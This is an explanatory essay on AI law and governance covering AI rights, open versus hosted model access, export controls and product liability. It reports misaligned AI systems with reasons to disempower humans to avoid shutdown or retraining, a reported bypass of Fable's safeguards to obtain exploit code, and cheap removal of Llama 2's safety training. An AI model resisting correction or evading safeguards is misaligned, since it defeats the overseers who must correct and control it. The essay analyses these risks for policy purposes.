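The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights without relying on moral status. Their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety* concerns capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. If people can switch off or retrain such a system at will, it has a reason to disempower them first, and people who expect this have a reason to act even sooner. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

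Salib and Goldstein would change these incentives by letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as companies can. A right against needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little in their view. Trade would give both sides a continuing benefit that a conflict would end. In a simplified version of the argument, an AI system gains $g$ from each year of trade and values each year at a fraction $\delta$ of the year before. It does better by keeping the peace if

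$$\frac{g}{1-\delta} > A$$

where $A$ is what it could expect to gain by attacking, allowing for the chance of defeat. If $\delta$ is 0.95, peace is worth 20 years of trade.

The proposal may weaken as AI systems improve, because both sides of the inequality could change. A system that could do everything better and more cheaply than people might gain little from trading with them. It would also be more likely to win a conflict, and could use the property it had earned to prepare for one. The proposal therefore works best while neither side could win easily and each still needs the other.

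It would also take away much of what a developer now owns. A right to keep earnings is little use to a system if its owner can take the money or retrain the system until it no longer wants to be paid. To make the rights effective, the law would have to limit the developer's control over both the money and the system's behaviour. But safety researchers want developers to keep the power to correct systems that turn out to have bad goals, and those are the systems Salib and Goldstein are writing about.

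Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its courts and agencies from granting AI legal personhood. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to own property or run companies. These laws can determine who may sue or own a house in the state, but not whether an AI system can suffer.

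People may also be able to get around laws that only deny AI systems personhood. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some states' business laws, a person could set up a limited liability company, agree that it will always act as a particular program directs, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. If courts did accept it, the legal person would be the company rather than the AI system making its decisions. With enough money, the company could then buy the weights of the model that runs it.

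## Who gets access: open weights, hosted services and restricted release

Someone has to decide who besides its owner may run an AGI. If AGI is software, the way software is usually distributed suggests that almost anyone should be allowed to. A finished program costs almost nothing to copy, so a seller gains from every extra customer. Many programmers also give their work away, and companies everywhere depend on Linux and other programs that anyone may download.

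The free software movement has turned the habit of sharing into a definite standard, and an open-weight model meets only some of it.

### The four freedoms and an open-weight model

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for users to control their own computing, calls a program free if users may run it for any purpose, study and change it, and pass on copies, changed or unchanged. Suppose the insurer downloads an open-weight model and checks it against this list.

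An insurer's freedom to use an open-weight model depends on the licence. Meta called Llama 2 open source, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission, as FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) points out. An insurer would be well below that limit. Some licences also forbid particular uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) says these include the licences of the Llama and Gemma families and many DeepSeek models, and reports that a French government centre prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical uses. In April 2026, however, the Free Software Foundation called "responsible AI" licences nonfree and unethical because they give the licensor power over users, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. If copyright doesn't cover weights, these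 restrictions may bind only people who agreed to them.

Whether the insurer can pass on copies also depends on the licence. A permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, lets it share the original weights or its own version.

The freedom to study and change the model is harder to assess. The insurer can train the model further without asking anyone, though this may have side effects. It can inspect every weight but may still not know why the model rates claims from a certain town as less credible. The FSF says people need a program's source code to study and change the program, and a model has no obvious equivalent of source code.

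### What counts as a model's source code

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, which requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. In October 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must share any training data it legally can and say where to get other available data. It only has to describe data that it cannot share, such as medical records.

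In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI argues that training data is not source code, because developers don't necessarily go back to the data to modify a trained model. It adds that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Volunteers who tested the OSI's definition of open-source AI found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral have open weights, but they did not qualify as open source because components were missing or their legal terms were unsuitable.

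The security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition terrible. For a neural network, he wrote, "the training data is the source code". Pappacoda (2025), in *Why you cannot apt install an LLM yet*, similarly compares a neural network, which turns training data into a model, to a compiler, which turns source code into a program. Pappacoda is a developer of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system with strict rules about what it includes. In 2025 another Debian developer, Mo Zhou, proposed that models released without their training data or training program should not count as free, but later withdrew the proposal, as Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records. Debian had already spent years distributing a backgammon program whose neural network weights would have failed this test.

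The FSF also wants training data to be free, but it can ask for this without classifying the data as source code. In its slides for FOSDEM, a free software conference, the FSF acknowledges that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code. A 2023 message on a GNU mailing list argues that weights should have a free licence whether they are data or object code, because they help control what the system does.

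Both sides of the dispute are partly right. A programmer uses a payroll program's source code both to find an error and to correct it, but with a model these two tasks require different files. An engineer who wants to correct a model's error about overtime pay trains the existing weights further, which supports the OSI. If she wants to know whether the error came from bad advice on an internet forum, she needs the training data, which supports Schneier.

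The data matters even more if someone has deliberately tampered with a model. A contributor to the Debian mailing list (2025) warns that companies have a financial incentive to train models to praise their own products or those of advertisers. The data would make it possible, though still difficult, to find such a bias.

### One terabyte and eight accelerators

Suppose the insurer's model has one trillion weights, also called parameters, and its developer stores each in one byte. The file then takes up

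$$10^{12} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 1\ \text{terabyte}$$

which fits on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could download it in a little over two hours.

Running the model quickly is more expensive, because the system has to keep the weights in the memory of accelerators, chips designed for this kind of arithmetic. An accelerator with 141 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's H200, holds only part of the file. The number needed is

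$$\frac{1000}{141} \approx 7.1$$

so the weights alone require eight. These leave 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the number to four, usually with some loss of accuracy.

If an accelerator costs $3 an hour to rent, eight cost about $210,000 a year. An insurer could easily pay that. A claimant who wanted to check the insurer's decisions with the same model could not run it on her laptop. She could pay a hosting company to run it for a few questions, but if the company turned her away, she would have to find another.

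A free copy therefore doesn't give people equal access. This matters more for an AI workforce than for a word processor, which works about as well on a cheap computer as on an expensive one. A firm that wanted to run 10,000 separate copies of the model at full speed would need 80,000 accelerators, although it would have the same file as everyone else.

Rebuilding the model is harder still. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 15 trillion tokens would require

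$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. If the insurer's eight accelerators together managed 3.2 million billion useful operations a second, they would finish in about 890 years. The complete training data would help an auditor and perhaps a rival developer, but the insurer could not use it to make its own copy from scratch.

### Who can refuse, monitor, alter or withdraw a model

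Developers can publish a model's weights, run it as a hosted service, or restrict it to approved users. They usually host restricted models too, because any approved user who received the weights could leak them.

| | Open weights | Hosted service | Approved users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a user | Nobody, once copies have spread | The host | The host, sometimes with a government |
| Monitor use | Whoever runs each copy | The host | The host, often more closely |
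| Alter the model | Anyone, in their own copy | The developer, for all customers | The developer, with different safeguards for different users |
| Withdraw the model | Nobody can recall every copy | The host | The host |

Anthropic has restricted the release of its strongest hacking models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted them to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

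On June 9 Anthropic released a successor under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and sent them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos did not have this safeguard for cybersecurity. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biomedical researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

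Software companies have long sold basic and professional editions of the same program, but customers can normally get the better one by paying more. Fable and Mythos cost the same, and only approved customers could get Mythos. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to look for misuse, even for business customers. An insurer using Fable to process claims would therefore have had to let Anthropic store that data for 30 days.

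Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using both models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone, including anyone who had built Fable into a claims system. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

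The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to the other models and the Amazon report could check it.

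The government approved a list of American organisations to use Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Anthropic restored Fable on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic kept the two-tier arrangement for version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November.

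### Arguments for and against open weights

Supporters of open weights could cite the shutdown as a good example of concentrated power, since one letter to one company had affected customers all over the world. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that businesses could run it on their own hardware, regardless of borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model a day later, according to Lawfare. Researchers at CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, concluded that allied governments that build their operations on American models become dependent on Washington. An open copy removes that risk, although its users still need accelerators.

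Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders, who must find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* opposed the shutdown partly because similar abilities were already available elsewhere. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the result suggests that withholding one would not have kept the ability from everyone else.

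Another argument for open weights is that they allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can test an open-weight model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, and they can be sure that nobody has changed it between tests, whereas a developer can change a hosted model at any time. But without the training data, researchers can still miss a fault that someone has hidden in the weights.

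The strongest argument against publishing weights is that nobody can recall them. If researchers find a serious danger in a hosted model, its developer can withdraw it the same day and restore it with better safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable. A developer that has published the weights can only ask people to delete them, which criminals will not do.

People can also remove an open model's safeguards. The classifiers that distinguish Fable from Mythos run outside the model, so anyone with the weights could leave them out. Refusals learned in training are only slightly harder to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues largely undid the safety training of a version of Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities.

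Keeping a model's weights private matters more the further the model is ahead of what attackers already have. If a comparable model will be freely available in six months, keeping the weights private gives defenders six months to repair their software, which is worthwhile only if they use the time. A developer can publish weights later but can't take them back once they are published, so it makes sense to start with restricted or hosted access when a model has a dangerous new ability. The argument is much weaker for an office assistant whose most dangerous abilities are already common.

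A general model makes this choice difficult because the same file may contain both the ability to process insurance claims and the ability to attack a network. If Anthropic's research on confining dangerous knowledge to removable modules succeeds, a developer could publish a model that can do office work but can't hack. Until then, an insurer that wants an independent copy of the best model is asking for far more than it needs to process claims.

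### Software and technology in export law

American export rules distinguish software (programs) from technology (information needed to develop, produce or use an item). The difference can determine who may work on a model inside the United States. Giving a foreign national there access to controlled technology or source code can count as an export to that person's country, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving them object code does not.

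In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list for the first time. It classified them as 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology, rather than D for software. Classifying them as software would have meant less state control in this case. Under the general rules, a foreign engineer at an American developer might have needed a licence to handle the weights as technology, but would not have needed one if the law had treated them as object code.

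The rule applied to models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, so the trillion-parameter model in the example would have fallen just below the threshold. The rule required a licence for every destination, subject to exceptions. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) reports that officials would presume approval for 18 destinations, including Japan and Germany, and denial for the rest. The rule did not cover open-weight models, so a developer might have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign buyer but not to publish them worldwide. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

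The order against Fable and Mythos could not rely on that category. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether the government could control the weights, the outputs or access to the running model. He thinks the law fits the weights best, but ordinary users of a hosted model never receive them. The government could plausibly restrict outputs that contain controlled information, such as the design of a radar component (an example Just Security also gives). But this would not obviously justify blocking every request, since most have nothing to do with weapons.

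Access is the hardest to call an export because a Fable user receives only answers. The Harvard essay considers the argument that a user could copy the model's abilities through distillation, but points out that people can also recover source code from object code with enough effort, and the law still doesn't treat handing over object code in the United States as an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether the existing law did.

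The November 2026 rule controls chips instead of classifying models. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or that have parent companies there. Data centres that already supply this much to such companies also need a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had previously described renting out computing power as a service outside the export rules.

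The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,832, which gives

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run 94 copies of the trillion-parameter model without reaching the limit. The rule is aimed at companies that want to train models or run them on a large scale, and it does little to stop one office from using a downloaded model. It also covers remote access used to train or supply models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

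Unlike the order against Fable, a country's export rule could leave hosted access open by requiring a licence to install a restricted model overseas but not to use it through a website or app. A foreign insurer could then keep sending claims to a model hosted in that country, but the developer would need a licence to install it in the insurer's own data centre.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

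An American developer could argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, allows it to publish its weights despite an export rule. The argument comes from a dispute in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The government treated encryption as a munition and told him he needed a licence.

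In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code is still expression even though a computer can run it. Making someone get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which courts allow only with strict safeguards. The licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and did not guarantee a prompt decision or proper review by a court.

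*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The panel stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it because the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* concludes that the debates after the encryption cases settled that governments can control intangible code. This is compatible with *Bernstein*, where the panel objected to how the licensing system worked.

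The argument that code is speech fits training code well, because people write and read it. It fits weights less well, because nobody writes them and most people who download them want to run the model rather than study the numbers. A developer could reply that interpretability researchers do study weights, and that publishing them is like publishing the results of an experiment. A court might accept this and still follow *Corley*, allowing a narrow restriction on weights with dangerous capabilities. It would have more reason to reject a licensing system with no clear standards or deadlines, even if it considered weights only weakly expressive.

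The order against Fable raised a different issue, because Anthropic wasn't trying to publish anything. Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that the model and its outputs were informational materials. Congress exempts such materials from one of the main sanctions laws, but the Commerce Department had acted under an export law without that exemption.

Even if courts fully accepted the speech argument, their rulings would only stop the government from forbidding publication. They would not give the insurer a right to the weights of a model its developer wants to keep private.

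## Who answers for harm: AI as a product, a service or a licensed activity

Suppose the insurer sells health cover, and its office system tells a customer with diabetes that she can safely stop her insulin for two days while it sorts out a prescription. She ends up in hospital. She could sue the insurer, the developer or both, and what she would have to prove depends partly on whether the law treats the system as a product or a service.

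### Products, services and contract terms

The maker of a defective product normally faces strict liability for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. When a service causes harm, the injured person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider took less care than a reasonable person would have. Negligence might be hard to prove, because the developer has the test records and employs the people who understand them.

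Software sellers also limit their liability by contract, typically to about a year's fees. If the insurer pays $200,000 a year and the system mistakenly pays out $5 million in claims, the insurer could recover at most 4% of its loss under such a cap. Calling the system a defective product would not help the insurer much, because American courts normally leave purely financial losses between businesses to the contract. The customer in hospital is in a better position because she never agreed to the developer's cap.

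### Defects in a system with no fixed purpose

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a bottle with a cracked neck. This rarely applies to a model, because every copy of the weights is the same. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning or because its design is unsafe. To judge a design, some courts ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. Under that second test, strict liability for a design can be close to liability for carelessness.

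A court can judge a table saw by asking whether a blade guard would have saved the user's finger and what the guard would have cost. With a general model, an engineer could train it to be more cautious about medicine, but this would also change its answers to other questions. The new design is worth having if

$$\sum_i n_i\,(p_i - p_i')\,L_i > C$$

where $n_i$ is how often people use the system for task $i$, $p_i$ and $p_i'$ are the chances of a harmful error before and after the change, $L_i$ is the average loss from such an error, and $C$ is the cost of the change, including any loss of usefulness. For the saw, the sum has only a few terms. For a general model it has thousands, nobody can list them all, and some may be negative because the training made the model worse at something.

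Suppose the system answers a million medical questions a year, and the training reduces dangerous answers from five to two per 100,000, preventing 30 a year. If the system also starts refusing 2% of the questions, about 20,000 people get no answer, and a few of them may come to harm. A jury would have to decide from evidence like this whether the original design was defective.

Under the broader European test, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains. In deciding this, a court must consider how the maker presented the product. If a company announces that it has built AGI, an injured customer's lawyer may therefore cite the announcement in a claim against it.

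Claimants can prove a defect more easily in the ordinary code around a model than in the model's weights. Anyone can understand an age check or a filter that sends questions about insulin to a nurse, and an expert can estimate what it would have cost to add one. Engineers also find this code easier to repair than the weights.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia took this approach in her lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Sewell, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. The company replied that the chatbot was a service. It also replied, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, that the chatbot was software rather than a tangible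 good.

In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for her claims about ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks or a way to exclude indecent content. The judge relied partly on an earlier Florida case, in which a man alleged that the Lyft app had distracted the driver who hit him and the court treated the app as a product.

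Google could also be liable as a component maker if Garcia proved that it had contributed technology to the chatbot and helped integrate its models into the app. A developer whose model is built into another company's claims software could face the same argument. The judge also let the negligence claim continue, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control, so part of the case would have survived even if the app had been only a service.

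Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive its chatbots' output. The judge let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In the judge's view, the company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises this analysis as cursory.

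Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for the defence side, treats the question as still open. The judge ruled before trial, when a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling decided what Garcia could try to prove. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope.

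No jury or appeals court considered the case. Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, on terms that were not immediately available. Character.AI was bankrupt by October.

### American cases and bills since *Garcia*

The larger test is in San Francisco, where a court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Five of the eight cases described in the motion to combine them concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The claimants allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic and that the chatbot reinforced users' delusions and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in these cases as a "software based service",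 according to the National Law Review. Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports that in October 2026, responding to three suits over a mass shooting, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

A social media ruling has encouraged claimants. On June 9, 2026, a California judge upheld a jury's award of millions of dollars against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm, regardless of the content the child saw there. Section 230 and the First Amendment therefore did not protect the companies. Meta expects to win on appeal.

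Separating design from content is harder with a chatbot than with Instagram, where engineers designed the endless feed and other people wrote the posts. A chatbot's sympathetic tone results from its training but is also part of what it writes. If a claimant attributes the tone to the chatbot's design, the developer will find it harder to argue that someone else supplied the content. However, a court that regards the output as speech might decide that the claimant is really objecting to words.

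Claimants also have to show the right kind of harm. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had addicted its customers, because New York product liability law requires a physical injury. Businesses that lose only money face a similar difficulty. Mondaq's *AI Product Liability* reports that the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for the cost of dealing with meritless court filings that someone prepared with AI.

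Congress could settle how AI is classified. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. But Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) reports that the bill would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, which is the test for negligence. A legislature can thus call AI a product without imposing the strict liability that people associate with products.

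### The European directive of December 2026

The European Union's new product liability directive imposes strict liability, though products that reach the market before December 9, 2026, remain under the 1985 rules. American defendants call their chatbots software to avoid product liability, but in Europe that classification makes AI a product. Britain may follow, since its Law Commission proposed similar treatment in October, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

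Member states have to pass their own laws to apply the directive, and some were slow to do so. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published draft legislation by December 4.

The customer in the example would have a good case under the new rules, which cover injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. She would still have to show a defect and a causal link, but a court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the developer refused. The developer could not use its contract with the insurer to avoid liability.

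The directive would not compensate a customer whose valid claim the system had rejected, because it excludes purely financial loss. It also excludes discrimination and breaches of privacy that cause no other damage. The insurer could not seek compensation either, because only natural persons can. Contracts and other laws therefore still govern much of the harm an office system is likely to do. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability to fill some of the gaps but withdrew it in 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

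Under the old rules, a kettle maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the kettle left the factory. A software maker often keeps control of its product after selling it, and under the directive that control lasts as long as the maker can supply updates. During this time, the maker is liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A court can also judge the product by what people were entitled to expect when it left the maker's control, rather than on the day of sale.

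For a hosted model, this control lasts as long as the service does. Suppose someone discovers in March a phrase that switches off the system's medical safeguards, and the developer still hasn't blocked it when the customer asks about insulin in June. The developer could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody knew the phrase when it launched the model in January.

Developers may rely instead on a defence for defects that nobody could have found, given the state of scientific knowledge, while the product was under the maker's control. A tester who asked enough questions about insulin could have found the fault without understanding its cause. This weakens any argument a developer could make that the fault was undiscoverable because nobody can read it in billions of weights.

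Control is less clear when the insurer runs downloaded weights, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make the insurer install it. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and puts it back on the market takes on the maker's liability, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). This could apply to a software company that retrains an open-weight model and sells the result to insurers.

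The directive exempts free and open-source software if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A university that published a model for anyone to use would be exempt, but a company that built the model into a claims system and sold it would be liable for the whole system, including the university's mistakes. The exemption may not cover many popular open-weight models. The directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and no limits on use or modification, but it is unclear what counts as a model's source code. In addition, a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting might be acting commercially.

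### Intended use under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm. Most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are those intended as safety components of certain products or for listed purposes, such as deciding who gets into a university or setting prices for life and health insurance. Handling claims for burst pipes is not on the list, so the same system could be high-risk in one of an insurer's departments and not in another.

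Classifying a system by its intended use is sensible if it has one job, but for a general agent it means that the developer's description of the product largely decides which rules apply. If the developer sells the system for ordinary office work and forbids using it to price health insurance in the instructions, the system is probably not high-risk when sold. An insurer that uses it for pricing anyway can become responsible for the developer's legal duties.

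But the insurer may not have decided to do that. If a manager tells an agent to reduce losses, it might start ranking health customers by their expected cost, which neither the developer nor the manager intended. Osmond and Jego argue in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that a fixed "intended purpose" makes little sense for a system that works out its own steps. They add that the Act's division between the provider of a system and its deployer stops working when the deployer turns someone else's open-weight model into an agent and connects it to a live database.

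The claim that developers cannot foresee an agent's intermediate actions goes too far. A dog's owner can foresee that it may bite someone without knowing whom. Likewise, a developer can anticipate that an agent with access to customer records may misuse them, even if the exact steps are unpredictable.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that people have distinct roles. Agents make all three assumptions less reliable. The paper describes an agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. The losses were small, but an agent with the same judgement and a larger budget could do serious damage without falling into a high-risk category.

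The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever the buyer's purpose. These rules are stricter for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The trillion-parameter model described earlier used nine times that many, so its developer would have to assess and reduce its large-scale risks even if every customer used it only for paperwork. The duties for high-risk systems, however, do not start until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

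### State laws for frontier developers

Compensation is a poor safeguard against very large disasters, because a company can lose no more than it has. If a disaster would cause a loss $L$ with probability $p$, and the developer's assets are $A$, the developer's own expected loss is only

$$p \times \min(L, A)$$

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $2 billion. A developer worth $500 billion could lose no more than that, so its own expected loss would be $500 million, and it would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed the risk. Anthropic acknowledged in a November filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

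Three American states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, whatever the models are sold to do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

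These laws avoid the problem of intended use, but they rely on training computation, which is an imperfect measure of capability. The trillion-parameter model falls just below California's threshold, as it did under the export rule. Later training also counts, so another 12% more computation would put the model over the threshold. A developer that found a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model and stay below it.

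None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission to release a model, and none would get the customer's hospital bill paid. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law mainly gives officials and the public information they could use to decide whether to act.

### Licences and the power to block a release

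Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a model until an official approves it, so any delay keeps the model off the market. If the government instead has to go to court to stop a release, the model can stay available while the case is pending. The choice matters most for open weights, because a court order is of little use once people have copied them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is closer to licensing. Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and hand over weights, code and training data on request. Releasing a model without complying would cost $1 million a day. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according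 to Reason. The government's later options under the bill include nationalisation.

In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the results and have independent evaluators check them. Developers could pay the evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

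The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, but a judge might well hesitate to call that risk imminent. The 30 dangerous medical answers a year in the earlier example would not qualify.

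CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would also forbid any other federal agency to suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this ban, since a Commerce Department order took Fable and Mythos offline in June without a judge's approval. But the ban is also a reasonable protection against officials who want to punish a company for other reasons.

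Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would authorize the government to halt the deployment of dangerous models. Critics also objected that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Democrats have largely resisted weakening the safeguards in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic later said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

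### Using business law to seek a halt

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court, seeking a much broader restriction than any of these bills would impose. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI want an immediate order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current one.

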